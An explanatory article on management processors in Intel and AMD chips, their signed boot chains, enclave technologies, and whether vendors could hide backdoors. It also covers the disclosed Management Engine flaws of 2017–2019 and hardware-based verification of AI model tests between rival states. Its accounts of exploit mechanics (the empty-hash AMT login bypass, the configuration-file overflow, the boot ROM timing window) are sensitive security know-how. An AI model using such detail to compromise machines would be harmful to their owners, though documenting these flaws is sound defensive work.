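# Management processors inside CPUs and GPUs and the suspicion of hidden vendor control

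## What a management processor is and why enclaves depend on it

A management processor is a small computer inside a larger chip, or in the chipset beside it, that runs the chip vendor's firmware separately from the main cores. Firmware is low-level software that operates hardware. The vendor almost always signs a management processor's firmware, and the hardware will not run firmware without that signature. Most recent PC and server processors contain a management processor. Intel has its Management Engine, AMD has its Platform Security Processor, and Nvidia builds comparable security controllers into its data-centre GPUs.

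Management processors are small computers inside CPUs and GPUs that start before the operating system, hold cryptographic keys and can reach parts of the machine that the owner's software cannot. They run vendor-signed firmware, most of which owners can neither read nor replace. Security researchers, and more recently governments, have therefore asked whether a vendor, or a state with power over the vendor, could use a management processor to spy on a machine, alter its results or switch it off. The same question applies to enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor meant to keep code and data hidden even from whoever operates the machine, because their protection depends on this firmware.

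### Why a chip contains a second computer

The main cores of a modern processor cannot start by themselves. In a white paper, Intel (2022) lists three jobs for what it now calls the Converged Security and Management Engine: starting the silicon, remote management and security. At power-up, the engine configures clocks and input-output pins, then authenticates and loads firmware for smaller controllers around the chip. An Intel machine cannot boot without a correct patch to the firmware of one of these, the power controller, and the engine applies that patch while the main CPU is still in reset. Later, the computer's start-up firmware, the BIOS, initialises main memory and signals the engine, which then reserves a region for its exclusive use.

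Key storage is the better argument for a separate processor, since an attacker who takes over the operating system should not also get the keys. At the factory, Intel burns a unique secret into each chip's fuses, which are write-once memory cells. On every start, the engine's first code reads the fuses, locks them until the next reset, derives working keys from the secret and erases its copy of the secret before any updatable firmware runs. Some of the working keys go into hardware slots, where firmware can use a key without reading its value.

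The engine can run while the rest of the machine is off to allow remote management. On business PCs with Intel's Active Management Technology, a technician can remotely switch the machine on, take over its screen and keyboard, or start it from a remote disk, as long as it has mains power and a network connection. Servers usually use a baseboard management controller for this, which is a separate chip on the server board and not part of the processor.

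### The start-up chain and its keys

In *Securing the Boot Process*, Jessie Frazelle compares start-up to a relay race. Each stage checks the digital signature on the next stage's code before handing over control. The signer creates the signature with a secret private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signer approved the code and that nobody has changed it since.

The first code to run on an Intel machine is the management engine's boot ROM, which is built into the silicon at the factory and can't be patched. It contains a hash, or short fingerprint, of Intel's public key. The engine's firmware is stored in a flash chip on the board, together with the full public key and a signature. The boot ROM checks the key against the hash, then the signature against the key, and runs the firmware only if both checks pass. Intel keeps the private keys in its own secured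 facility and changes them with each major generation.

Once the main CPU leaves reset, a feature called Boot Guard can extend the chain to the computer maker's firmware. The CPU's microcode finds and runs a small module signed by Intel. TianoCore's *Additional Control Flows* describes how this module then verifies the initial boot block, the first piece of the maker's code. The computer maker burns the fingerprint for that check into fuses during manufacture, according to the guide *Intel® Boot Guard*.

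AMD arranges the steps a little differently. IOActive's *Exploring AMD Platform Secure Boot* (2024) describes a sequence in which only the Platform Security Processor runs after a reset, and it keeps the main cores stopped. It compares AMD's root key with a hash programmed into the processor, uses the root key to check the computer maker's signing key, and uses the maker's key to check the first part of the maker's firmware. Then it releases the cores, and the maker's code verifies the rest. IOActive found that PC makers had left this protection off on almost every system it tested, and Acer replied that the feature was optional on consumer products.

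| What runs | What vouches for it | Who holds the signing key |
|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM of the management processor | Nothing; it is part of the silicon | No key exists; the chip vendor wrote the code |
| Management firmware | A signature under the vendor's key | Chip vendor |
| First block of the computer's own firmware | A signature that vendor-signed code checks | Computer maker; on AMD machines AMD must also have signed the maker's key |
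| Rest of that firmware | A check of the computer maker's design | Computer maker |
| Bootloader | A list of trusted certificates and checksums | Software publishers on a list that the owner can edit |

The owner has a say only in the last row. Once a manufacturer has enabled Boot Guard, nobody can turn it off, and the machine will no longer start if the owner replaces the manufacturer's firmware with open-source firmware.

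Security engineers call the component at the bottom of such a chain the root of trust, because every later check assumes that it behaves correctly. If the boot ROM contains a mistake, no update can remove it. A valid signature identifies who approved the code but does not show what the code does. Frazelle likewise notes that a matching firmware measurement shows that the expected code is running, but that a user cannot rule out a backdoor in code whose source is secret.

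### Why the operating system cannot see below itself

Software on the main cores runs at different privilege levels, called rings. Ordinary programs run in ring 3, and the kernel, the central part of the operating system, runs in ring 0. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) explains that if a program in ring 3 attempts a privileged instruction, the processor stops it and transfers control to the kernel.

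The numbering has since extended below zero. Frazelle's *Open Source Firmware* (2019) puts the hypervisor, the program that creates and runs virtual machines, at ring −1. Ring −2 holds the start-up firmware and system management mode, a processor mode for power and hardware events. The management engine is ring −3. That last label is slightly misleading, because the management processor is a separate processor with its own rings, but it does convey the order of power. Frazelle finds it perverse that the code with the most privilege is the least visible to outsiders.

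A kernel inspects memory by requesting the contents of an address from the hardware. Intel isolates the engine's internal memory from the main cores, so these requests can't reach it. When the engine runs short of space, it moves some of its code and data to main memory, but first encrypts them with keys that only the engine has. An antivirus program in ring 0 can therefore report that a machine is clean without being able to inspect the levels beneath it.

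Joanna Rutkowska's classic paper *Intel x86 considered harmful* (2015) describes a hypothetical implant in the Management Engine that searches the computer's memory for encryption keys, stores them, and wakes when a particular wireless packet arrives. The operating system would have no way to notice it. Rutkowska argued that such an implant was possible but did not present evidence that anyone had built one.

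### Two rival states and one machine

Suppose two rival states agree not to deploy AI models with certain dangerous abilities, and one must let the other test a model. The owner will not hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone who has them has the model, and the tester will not reveal its questions because the owner could then prepare the model to pass. They agree to use a machine in a data centre that neither side fully controls. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) examines arrangements of this kind.

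An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is the usual technical proposal for protecting a virtual machine from whoever runs the computer. In the ordinary ring model, whoever runs the hypervisor can read every virtual machine on it. In *Hardware VM Isolation in the Cloud*, AMD's David Kaplan describes his company's version, in which the hypervisor still decides when a virtual machine runs and how much memory it gets, but cannot read or alter the contents. The hardware encrypts each virtual machine's memory under its own random key. A table records who owns each page of memory, and the processor blocks writes from anyone else. Software cannot edit this table directly.

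Neither state can see any of this from a distance, so both need remote attestation, a signed statement by the chip about the hardware and software it is running. With AMD's design, the test could go as follows:

1. Both states read the test program in advance and compute its measurement, a hash of the code and data that the virtual machine will load.
2. The hypervisor passes that code to the chip's security processor, which measures it independently.
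3. The program, now running, creates a pair of encryption keys and requests a report that includes a fingerprint of its public key.
4. The security processor signs the report, which also lists firmware versions, with a key unique to that chip.
5. Each state checks that the signature leads back to AMD's certificate, that the measurement matches, and that the report answers a fresh random number, so that nobody can pass off an old one.
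6. The owner then encrypts the weights to the program's public key, the tester does the same with its questions, and the program releases only a short result, such as pass or fail.

Parties who are not enemies have already done something close to this. In a pilot, the UK AI Security Institute used existing enclave technology to run confidential safety evaluations with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, according to Baker and colleagues.

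The two states must still trust the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the enclave's guarantees to hold. *They don't care about this* (2026) lists the processor, the enclave firmware and the enclave's own code. The list excludes the hypervisor and the data-centre staff, which is the method's main attraction. The states can read the enclave's own code, but the processor and its firmware come from the vendor. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) divides attestation into four levels, from the processor package and its security engine at the bottom to the applications at the top, so attestation of the test program depends on attestation of the vendor's parts.

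The vendor also vouches for the signature on an attestation report. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that the vendor knows the attestation key, or the secret from which the chip derives it, and endorses the key under its own root certificate. A dishonest vendor could therefore issue a report that passes verification for a machine with no working enclave. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) treats trust in the vendor's infrastructure as one factor in how strong the evidence is. A bank renting cloud servers can accept having to trust the vendor. But if the vendor has its headquarters in one of our two states, the other state is relying on a company that its rival's courts can command.

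*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also treats hardware backdoors as highly relevant to verification between states, though they are often not a concern in ordinary security. It extends this concern to every firm in the supply chain, naming Nvidia, TSMC, Micron and Intel. Baker and colleagues suggest that it may be feasible to revoke keys so that a verifier chosen by the parties, rather than the vendor, approves firmware. This would not reveal what the vendor had already built into the silicon.

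### Backdoor, flaw, malicious update and disclosed control

Public argument about these processors tends to merge four different things, and each would leave different evidence.

A disclosed control function is one the vendor documents, such as the remote power switch in Intel's management technology. The evidence for such a function is a manual, ideally a setting that turns it off, and behaviour that agrees with both. Zdziarski (2016), in *Backdoor*, proposes that a mechanism is a backdoor only if it subverts the purposes disclosed to the owner, runs without the owner's consent and is controlled by an undisclosed party. A fully documented function does not meet that test. It may still be objectionable, and Zdziarski considers openly imposed government surveillance tools worse than backdoors. He also insists that the disclosure must reach the owner. The Clipper chip, an encryption chip from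 the US National Security Agency, let law enforcement decrypt calls, as the press had reported. But the manual for the AT&T telephone device that contained the chip did not mention this, so he classes the chip's use in that device as a backdoor.

Accidental flaws are far more common than deliberate backdoors. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities that researchers and vendors found during 2024 in Intel's and AMD's enclave and root-of-trust technologies. A flaw typically lets an attacker push a program into a state its designers never intended, for instance by sending more data than a buffer can hold.

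*Backdoors*, by Thomas and Francillon, breaks a deliberate backdoor down into an input, a trigger, a payload and the privileged state that the payload opens. The clearest sign of intent is an explicit trigger. One D-Link router, for example, skipped its login for any browser that identified itself with a particular string. Code that only raises privileges and is never reached in normal operation also suggests intent, as does a revision history in which the weakness appears with no legitimate reason for the change. When only compiled firmware is available, an analyst can look for such unexplained changes by comparing successive versions.

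A careful insider would plant something that looks like an ordinary bug. Thomas and Francillon call this a deniable backdoor and concede that no technical test can separate it from an accident. When a serious flaw is found in a management processor's firmware, neither the flaw itself nor the vendor's statement that it was a mistake proves whether it was deliberate. Evidence of intent has to come from outside the code, from documents or witnesses.

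A malicious update can work even if the chip had no defect when it was sold. The vendor, a thief with its signing key, or a government acting through a secret order could write and sign new firmware, and the boot ROM would accept it. Zdziarski calls an update service a backdoor if a government secretly controls it, but only compromised if criminals have broken into it. Inspecting the machine on the day of purchase cannot detect either. The sign would be a validly signed image that the vendor never published or that reached only selected customers.

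Each AMD chip signs attestation reports with a key tied to its firmware version, so outdated firmware can't be passed off as a repaired release. This protects against attackers who exploit old flaws, but not against AMD, which signs every firmware version and certifies every key.

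## Intel's Management Engine: what it can reach and what is known of its code

Intel's management processor has its origins in the remote administration of office PCs. *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer*, by Ermolov and Goryachy, dates the first version of Active Management Technology, Intel's remote-administration product, to 2005. *Intel AMT. Stealth Breakthrough*, by Evdokimov, Ermolov and Malyutin, traces the Management Engine to business chipsets of 2006 and reports that every Intel chipset from the 5 series of 2010 onward contains it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, says most Intel chipsets have included it since 2008.

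Early engines were part of the northbridge, the chip that linked the processor to main memory. With the 5 series, Intel moved the engine to the Platform Controller Hub, a companion chip that handles slower connections such as USB, storage and networking. People often describe the engine as part of the CPU itself. EFF did too, but corrected its text after Intel objected.

The engine's name depends on the type of machine and has changed over time. On a support page, Intel lists both Management Engine and Server Platform Services as former names of the Converged Security and Management Engine (CSME), but it still uses Server Platform Services for server firmware. Intel (2020) describes each variant's functions in a white paper on a hardware flaw in the engine.

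| Variant | Machines | Main functions |
|---|---|---|
| Management Engine (ME), now CSME | Desktops, laptops, workstations | Start-up, Boot Guard, key storage, copy protection for video; remote administration on business models |
| Trusted Execution Engine (TXE), later CSE | Tablets and low-power systems | Mostly the same, without remote administration |
| Server Platform Services (SPS) | Servers | Start-up, Boot Guard on most platforms, power management and telemetry on many |

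### What the engine can reach

According to Intel, the engine's hardware includes a 32-bit processor based on the old 486 design, between 512 and 1,920 kilobytes of internal memory, an encryption accelerator and a protected clock. On Comet Lake PCs, the engine also reserves 8 to 32 megabytes of main memory. It can run without the main CPU, in a state that Ermolov and Goryachy call M3. An owner can be certain that it has stopped only by disconnecting mains power and any battery.

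The engine's firmware includes drivers for wired and wireless network controllers. When remote administration is active, the wired network hardware sends messages for certain ports straight to the engine. The operating system never receives them, so its firewall cannot block them. According to EFF, remote administration over Wi-Fi needs the operating system's support once that system is running.

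Intel writes that the engine has "a limited number of interfaces" to the rest of the machine, but outside researchers describe broader access. *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, published in 2017 by the Russian security company Positive Technologies, argues that the engine can get at almost all data on the computer because the controller hub carries almost all traffic between the processor and external devices. Ermolov and Goryachy, who work for the same company, add that the engine has hardware for intercepting some user activity. Neither publication shows an engine collecting such data on a machine in normal use.

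Main memory is the most important case. Intel processors have a unit called VT-d that checks each device's memory requests against tables that the operating system or hypervisor maintains. Intel states that a properly configured VT-d blocks rogue requests even from a compromised engine, because the engine's requests carry ordinary device identifiers. But in *Last barrier destroyed*, a later study of the engine's keys, Positive Technologies says the engine has unrestricted access to memory, though it also praises the engine's architecture as highly reliable.

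Both descriptions can be correct. The engine has a path to main memory, which the operating system can block only if VT-d is on and set up properly. The owner must also trust Intel's hardware to enforce VT-d's tables against Intel's own engine.

### Active Management Technology

Active Management Technology (AMT) is an application that runs on the engine, but many machines have the engine without AMT. Intel sells AMT with business PCs under its vPro brand and does not support it on consumer models, Atom systems or servers. Macs with Intel processors had the engine but not AMT.

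Besides remote power and screen control, AMT keeps an inventory of the hardware, wakes the machine on a schedule and stores a log of events. It has its own web server, which administrators reach through ports 16992 and 16993. AMT does not listen for network commands until someone provisions it, which includes setting a password. In its 2017 post, EFF found that machines commonly came with AMT enabled but not provisioned.

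An intruder who takes over AMT has the powers of an IT technician but does not control the engine. EFF points out that the intruder cannot read memory directly. They have to work through the screen and keyboard, or start the machine from their own disk image.

The separation between AMT and the engine is partly a matter of configuration. Intel made 1.5-megabyte and 5-megabyte versions of the engine's firmware, and the larger one could contain the AMT code even on machines sold without vPro. Evdokimov and colleagues wrote a tool that sends activation commands to the engine from Windows, and used it to switch on AMT in two Gigabyte desktop boards sold without vPro. Owners of these boards had no menu for switching it off. The tool worked on 6 to 9 series chipsets, but the team had not managed to activate AMT on the 100 and 200 series. From engine version 15, Intel added a way to disable the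 AMT hardware on machines without vPro.

Attackers have also used AMT's documented features. In 2017 Microsoft's security team reported that a group called PLATINUM was communicating with infected machines through AMT's serial channel, which bypasses the operating system's network software.

### What reverse engineers found in version 11

Version 11 of the engine appeared in 2015 with Intel's 100-series chipsets, which had a redesigned controller hub. Earlier engines had used an ARC processor, whose instruction set was unfamiliar to most analysts, and a commercial operating system called ThreadX. Version 11 has an x86 core and runs a modified version of MINIX, a small operating system originally written for teaching. The new hub contains three x86 cores, one each for the Management Engine, the sensor hub and the Innovation Engine. Intel can enable or disable the last two by model, but the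 Management Engine's core is always on.

The change to x86 let researchers use ordinary analysis tools, but first they had to unpack the code. Intel compresses many of the firmware's modules with Huffman coding, which gives common values short bit patterns and rare values long ones. Intel says it does this to save space. Decoding the modules requires the table that matches patterns to values, but Intel built that table into the flash-memory controller, so a copy of the firmware does not include it.

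Enthusiasts had already reconstructed the table for versions 6 to 10. In 2017 Dmitry Sklyarov, Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of Positive Technologies recovered the tables for version 11 and published a program that unpacks its firmware. They could then follow the engine's start-up:

1. After its signature check, the boot ROM loads a small second-stage loader from flash.
2. The loader verifies the kernel, a system library and a module called BUP, short for "bring-up", and starts the kernel.
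3. BUP initialises the clock and power controllers, sets up Boot Guard and waits for the main processor to start.
4. The BIOS reports that main memory is ready, and BUP starts the remaining essential processes from a signed list.

If one of the essential processes fails to start, BUP will not start the computer. The team concluded that no machine with a 100-series or later chipset can start without valid engine firmware. Tools that cut down the firmware, and the HAP bit that halts the engine early, therefore have to leave the first stages in place.

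The boot ROM took longer to obtain. Positive Technologies found pre-release firmware on the internet with a section that replaces the ROM during testing, and inferred from that section what the ROM does. Later in 2017, after finding a serious flaw in the engine, Ermolov and Goryachy reported that they had copied the ROM itself.

Intel's later documents confirm the main findings, including the 486-based core, the MINIX design and the compression table in hardware. This is good evidence that the engine runs the unpacked code, but large gaps remain.

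| Subject | What Intel documents | What outsiders found or inferred | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A small kernel based on MINIX, with all other programs at a lower privilege level | The same general design, plus a Java machine | The source code |
| Boot ROM | Its tasks, in order | The contents for version 11 | Whether the ROM in a given chip matches Intel's description |
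| Commands from the operating system | The message channel, called HECI | The format of some commands | A complete public list of commands |
| Main memory | Access that VT-d can block | A path to all of it | What an engine reads on a machine in use |
| Each chip's master key | Intel generates it and sends it, encrypted, to the factory | How the ROM derives other keys from it | How long Intel keeps copies |

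On engines up to version 14, a machine whose attestation key had been compromised could fetch a new one from an Intel server. Intel says the server could deliver keys only to repaired firmware because the chip's ROM derived a key for the exchange from the master key. Intel's server presumably needed the same derived key, which suggests that Intel kept some secret for every chip. From version 15, the engine creates replacement keys without contacting a server.

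### The EFF's demands and Intel's denial

In May 2017, a week after the announcement of a flaw that let attackers bypass AMT's password, EFF published four demands:

- Intel should document the modules installed on its engines and their interfaces.
- Customers should have a way to audit the code for vulnerabilities.
- Intel should support a way to disable the engine or, if that is impossible, allow owners to install a minimal firmware image that the public can audit.
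- Owners who need the engine for features such as Boot Guard should have an auditable image that does only that work, or a supported way to choose the modules themselves.

EFF objected in particular to modules for tracking and wiping stolen laptops, which it thought owners should be free to refuse, and to a copy-protection module that it thought worked against owners' interests. It warned that Intel processors might be unsuitable for many kinds of critical infrastructure until Intel acted. It criticized the Management Engine's secrecy, security flaws and lack of an opt-out, but did not accuse Intel of planting a backdoor.

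Other critics did make that accusation, including the security researcher Damien Zammit and the developers of Libreboot, a free replacement for a computer's start-up firmware. Zammit stressed that the engine could read memory without the main cores detecting it and could send network packets that bypass the operating system's firewall. Intel replied that it does not put backdoors in its products and that they do not let it control or access computers without the end user's explicit permission. In another statement, it denied taking part in any effort to weaken the security of its technology.

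Nobody outside Intel can check that denial against the source code, but the compiled code gives it some support. Positive Technologies had every reason to publicise a backdoor in version 11, yet its two 2017 publications report only bugs, design weaknesses and an undocumented switch, and no deliberate backdoor. This evidence covers only one version, and one of the bugs could be a disguised backdoor. The critics had shown what the engine could do, but not that Intel used it that way.

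Intel has since partly met the first demand. Its researchers presented the engine's design at Black Hat in 2019, in a talk titled *Behind The Scenes Of Intel Security And Manageability Engine*, and the 2022 white paper describes many of the modules and their privileges. Intel also reports external audits and independent code reviews, but because it commissions these reviews and controls the code, owners have to take the results on trust.

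### Whether SGX and TDX depend on the engine

In its documents, Intel explicitly places the engine outside the trusted computing base of SGX, one of its two enclave technologies, except for two services that some SGX programs use on PCs. The conclusion that the engine is also outside the trusted computing base of TDX, the other enclave technology, is an inference from the categories Intel uses.

Software Guard Extensions, or SGX, protects a part of a single program. The best evidence on whether the engine can reach that part is Intel's 2020 white paper on a flaw that might let an attacker take control of the engine's boot ROM and obtain its master and attestation keys. Such an attack would compromise the engine almost completely, yet Intel lists SGX among the CPU-based technologies that the flaw does not affect.

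The exceptions are a secure clock and a monotonic counter, which the engine provides only on client machines. A monotonic counter can only go up, so an enclave can use it to detect when someone has replaced its saved data with an older copy. An attacker who controlled the engine could defeat that check. Ermolov and Goryachy list SGX among the engine's related technologies, possibly because of these services.

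Trust Domain Extensions, or TDX, protects whole virtual machines, so it is the more relevant technology for a data centre. In its white paper on TDX, Intel lists four trusted components:

- the TDX module, which is Intel-signed software that manages the protected virtual machines;
- Intel's authenticated code modules, which include the loader for the TDX module;
- the quoting enclave, which signs attestation reports;
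- the CPU hardware.

Everything else is untrusted, including the BIOS, the hypervisor, attached and integrated devices, and "other platform firmware". Intel does not name the Management Engine in either group. But it elsewhere defines the engine as a device on the PCI Express bus, and the engine's code is platform firmware, so the engine fits two of the untrusted categories.

The hardware enforces this division through encryption. As in AMD's design, each protected virtual machine has its own memory key, and the CPU attaches a key identifier to every memory request. The hardware aborts any device request that carries a protected machine's identifier, and a device that uses an ordinary identifier receives a fixed pattern instead of the data. *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review* (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023), a study by Google engineers, reports that the hardware drops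 device requests for private memory however the host has configured VT-d. Unlike ordinary memory protection, TDX therefore does not depend on the operator's settings. A hostile engine could still stop the computer from working, because TDX does not guarantee availability.

Some indirect risks remain. Aktas and colleagues warn, without having tested it, that a server's baseboard management controller, which TDX also treats as untrusted, might disturb the power supply so that the CPU skips a security check. The engine loads the firmware of the chipset's power controller, so a similar attack from the engine is conceivable, but neither Intel's white papers nor the Google review examines it. The engine also authorises debugging of the chipset. According to Aktas and colleagues, unlocking SGX debugging on the CPU clears the production keys and invalidates the attestation signature, so a remote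 verifier would notice.

Even with the engine excluded, Intel's trusted components remain. One of the most critical is MCHECK, a program inside the CPU's microcode update that verifies the machine's configuration before TDX starts. Intel delivers MCHECK encrypted. The Google engineers could not read its source code in 2023, and Google again had no access to it in a later review of TDX 1.5.

Aktas and colleagues read the source code of the TDX module and its loaders. Over nine months they confirmed ten security issues, all of which Intel addressed before the production release. The most serious was a mistake in how an authenticated code module handled interrupts. It would have let an attacker run untrusted code with the module's privileges and compromise any protected virtual machine, without needing the Management Engine.

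### Which controllers current Xeon servers carry

Intel's server platforms, like its PCs, long had an engine in a separate chipset. Intel lists version 6 of the SPS firmware for Eagle Stream, the platform of the fourth-generation Xeon processors on which TDX first appeared. SPS is still in service. *2025.2 IPU* (2025), a list of security advisories from the server maker MiTAC Computing, includes a June 2025 advisory for SPS.

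The main Xeon 6 platform, Birch Stream, is an exception. When ServeTheHome tested a server with two Xeon 6780E processors, it found no separate chipset, which is where the engine would normally be. Intel's newer Xeon 6900E+ processors use the same platform family. However, Intel confirmed in February 2026 that the entry-level Xeon 6300 series still has a separate chipset, so the brand name doesn't reliably indicate whether a server has one.

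Xeon 6 processors on Birch Stream contain a management controller. In August 2025 Intel disclosed a high-severity flaw in what it calls the out-of-band management services module of these chips (Intel, 2025). The flaw could let someone who already had high privileges gain more, and Intel released microcode updates to fix it. Intel does not say in its advisory whether this module now starts the chip and holds keys in place of the engine, or whether SPS firmware runs elsewhere in the processor.

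The change makes the inference about TDX less certain. An engine in a separate chipset is clearly distinct from the CPU, but the new module is part of the Xeon 6 processor, and Intel counts "CPU hardware" as trusted. Intel wrote its TDX white paper before Xeon 6 existed, so a verifier would need a newer statement from Intel on whether the trusted hardware includes the module.

Intel's Core Ultra 200V laptop processors also include a Partner Security Engine, which runs the firmware of Microsoft's Pluton security processor, according to IOActive's *Windows 11 Upgrade The Hardware Security Focused Refresh* (2025). The owner of such a laptop depends on privileged firmware from both Intel and Microsoft.

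## Critical flaws found in Intel's Management Engine

Between 2017 and 2019 Intel disclosed three serious flaws in its Management Engine. One let attackers log in to Active Management Technology (AMT), the remote-administration program on business PCs, without its password. Another let researchers make the engine run code that Intel had not signed. The third is in the engine's boot ROM, which no update can change.

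### The login bypass in Active Management Technology

AMT's web server can check a password without receiving it. It sends the browser a random value, and the browser returns a hash of that value combined with the password. The firmware computes the same hash and compares the two. Evdokimov and colleagues traced the flaw to this comparison, which covered only as many characters as the browser had sent, so an empty response counted as a match.

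Maksim Malyutin, a member of that team, reported the flaw, and Intel announced it on 1 May 2017 as CVE-2017-5689. In its advisory, Intel (2017) scored the network version of the attack at 9.8 on the standard ten-point severity scale. The attacker needed no account and no action by the user, only network access to a machine with AMT set up. If AMT was not set up, someone with an ordinary local account could set it up, and Intel scored that attack at 8.4.

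An intruder could use every AMT function, even on a machine that was switched off, and could reach some machines directly from the internet. The CERT Coordination Center's *Intel Active Management Technology (AMT) does not properly enforce access control* (2017) went further, warning that an attacker might run arbitrary code, and CERT-EU's *UPDATE Critical Privileges Escalation Vulnerability in Intel AMT Service* cited researchers who stressed AMT's direct access to memory. The published attack gave the intruder only an administrator's powers, but an administrator can run arbitrary code on the main processor by starting the machine from another disk image.

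The flaw affected firmware versions 6 to 11.6. Version 6 came with Intel's 2010 chipsets, so products containing the flaw had been on sale for about seven years. Consumer and server firmware did not contain it. An ordinary update fixed the flaw completely, and Intel prepared one for every affected generation, but owners had to get it from their computer's manufacturer. Intel published a guide to temporary protections for owners whose manufacturer did not have the update ready.

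### Unsigned code on the engine

Eight weeks after that announcement, Mark Ermolov and Maxim Goryachy of Positive Technologies reported a deeper flaw. The engine's start-up module reads a configuration file for debugging hardware. *How to Hack a Turned-Off Computer, or Running Unsigned Code* explains that Intel's programmers reserved 808 bytes for this file, but the module copied in the whole file regardless of length. A longer file overwrote neighbouring memory, a mistake known as a buffer overflow. Intel's signature covered the engine's code but not this file.

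To guard against such overflows, Intel had each process keep a random check value beside its data and stop if the value had changed. But the engine also kept important pointers in the same stretch of memory, and the researchers changed those to take control before the module reached the check. They could then start their own process with the engine's highest privileges.

With that access they copied the boot ROM, opened the engine's hardware debugging interface, extracted two of its keys and bypassed Boot Guard, which checks the computer maker's firmware. They also enabled AMT on a machine sold without it. Intel (2017) stated in advisory SA-00086 that an attacker could impersonate the engine, which undermines its attestation, and run code that neither the user nor the operating system would see.

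Intel said that the flaw required local or physical access, and rated it 8.2 on the assumption that the attacker already had high privileges on the machine. Ermolov and Goryachy agreed that the attacker had to be able to write to the engine's part of the flash chip, which was possible if the manufacturer had chosen careless settings or the attacker had a few minutes with the case open. But they said an attacker could also do this remotely if AMT was on, the attacker had the AMT password, the BIOS had an option for rewriting the flash, and the BIOS password was blank or known to the attacker. On a machine without the May update, the login bypass removed the need for the AMT password. Intel's description was fair for this flaw alone, but it understated the risk to machines that were also vulnerable to the login bypass.

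Some manufacturers had made local attacks easier. In June 2018, Apple fixed an error in its own firmware that had let attackers exploit a critical Management Engine flaw, according to a post collected by Firmware Security.

The flaw the researchers found affected version 11 of the engine, which was two years old, and its server and low-power variants. Intel then found more problems in its own review, including overflows in AMT that went back to version 6. Attackers could exploit only one problem in the advisory over a network, and they needed an AMT administrator's credentials to do so. Intel planned no fix for versions 6 and 7, which it no longer supported, although it had fixed the login bypass in both six months earlier.

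Intel released its updates on 20 November 2017, nearly five months after the report. Ermolov and Goryachy objected that these did not stop an attacker with access to the flash chip. The boot ROM still accepted the old firmware, whose signature remained valid, so the attacker could reinstall the vulnerable version and exploit it. Intel later conceded this in its white paper on the boot ROM flaw, which lists physical rollback to such firmware as an exception to the protection Intel's updates provide.

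### The boot ROM flaw

Other small controllers in the chipset, such as the one that manages a laptop's motion sensors, can exchange data directly with the engine's internal memory. A hardware gate controls which of them have this access. On the affected chips, the gate is open whenever the engine comes out of a reset, and the boot ROM closes it several hundred microseconds later. During that interval, a hostile controller can read the engine's memory or alter the data the ROM is working on.

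SecurityWeek reported that Intel first heard of the flaw, CVE-2019-0090, from a partner company and issued an advisory in May 2019. Positive Technologies later found it independently. TechCentral.ie's *Intel CSME flaw is unpatchable, researchers warn* gives its severity score as 7.1, well below that of the login bypass.

An attacker has to control one of the few controllers with this access and use it at exactly the right moment. Intel stresses that Positive Technologies worked on a board whose manufacturer had skipped the "end of manufacturing" step, which locks the flash settings and moves the fingerprint of the manufacturer's signing key from flash into permanent fuses. The omission let the researchers load their own sensor firmware.

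In Positive Technologies' *Unfixable vulnerability in Intel chipsets threatens users and content rightsholders*, Ermolov described more ordinary opportunities for attack: a lost or stolen laptop, or a dishonest supplier or employee. He also thought remote attacks were possible in some cases, such as when a manufacturer allows remote updates of the sensor firmware.

An attacker could gain more than in 2017. Intel accepts that an attacker might take over the ROM, load their own engine firmware and obtain the chipset key, from which the engine derives most of its other keys. They could then start the machine with unauthorised firmware, read secrets in the engine's built-in Trusted Platform Module (TPM, a store for disk-encryption and other keys) and pass off another computer as the victim's.

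Positive Technologies' announcement made the theft of this key sound closer than it was. The chipset key is stored encrypted in the fuses, protected by a second key that a whole generation of chips shares. *Intel x86 Root of Trust* (jake, 2020), on the Linux news site LWN.net, quotes the company's blog acknowledging this limit at the time. Five years later, Positive Technologies' *Last barrier destroyed, or compromise of Fuse Encryption Key* reported that the team had used the flaw to copy a boot ROM, but had not built a working method of reaching the fuse keys this way because the timing made the attack unstable.

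Positive Technologies wrote that "No firmware updates can fix the vulnerability", while Intel says it has mitigated the flaw. Both are right. The open gate remains in the silicon, but on one major family of chipsets, Intel's updated firmware blocks the other controllers' path each time before the engine sleeps or resets, and restores it once the gate is closed. This protection lasts only while the updated firmware is in place. Intel also acknowledges that it can no longer securely issue new attestation keys to a machine once an attacker has compromised its ROM.

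The affected chips go back to 2015, so the flaw was about four years old when Intel published its advisory. In newer chips the gate is closed from the start. Intel sets out which generations have which flaw, and which can refuse older firmware in hardware:

| Chips | Unsigned-code flaw of 2017 | Boot ROM flaw | Hardware protection against rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 200 series chipsets; first Xeon Scalable servers | Yes | Yes | None |
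| Atom C3000 server chips | Yes | Yes | None |
| Apollo Lake low-power chips | Yes | Yes | If the computer maker enabled it |
| Gemini Lake low-power chips | No | Yes | If the computer maker enabled it |
| Cannon Point chipsets (300 series) | No | Yes | If the maker's BIOS supports it |
| Ice Lake, Comet Lake and later; fourth-generation Xeon | No | No | Not needed against these two flaws |

No update can protect the chips in the first two rows against a person who has physical access and an old firmware image. This matters for data centres because those rows include servers.

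### What researchers later did with the old flaws

In March 2025 Positive Technologies announced that it had extracted the generation-wide key from Apollo Lake and Gemini Lake processors, used in inexpensive laptops and embedded devices. Intel had stored the key using a less protected mode of the engine's key store. Anyone who can run code at the right stage can recover the key, and since all chips of a generation share it, one extraction weakens them all. An attacker still needs each machine's encrypted fuse contents. The team obtained these for Apollo Lake through another flaw, from 2021, by briefly disturbing the chip's voltage so that its debugging lock failed.

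In its press release, carried by Zawya, the company warned that someone could plant spyware in the engine during assembly or repair without soldering anything. It noted that Intel had stopped making the chips but that they remained in cars and other devices, and complained that Intel had rejected the report. In *Fuse Encryption Key* (2025), Intel replied that it had already mitigated every flaw involved, that the researchers had physical access to outdated machines, and that the computer's manufacturer had skipped the end-of-manufacturing step. Intel said systems with the updates and correct factory settings were safe. Owners can check those settings with CHIPSEC, an open-source tool from Intel.

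Intel's assurance applies only if the manufacturer finished its work, so the owner has to rely on the manufacturer. On chips that do not support rollback protection, the manufacturer could not have enabled it.

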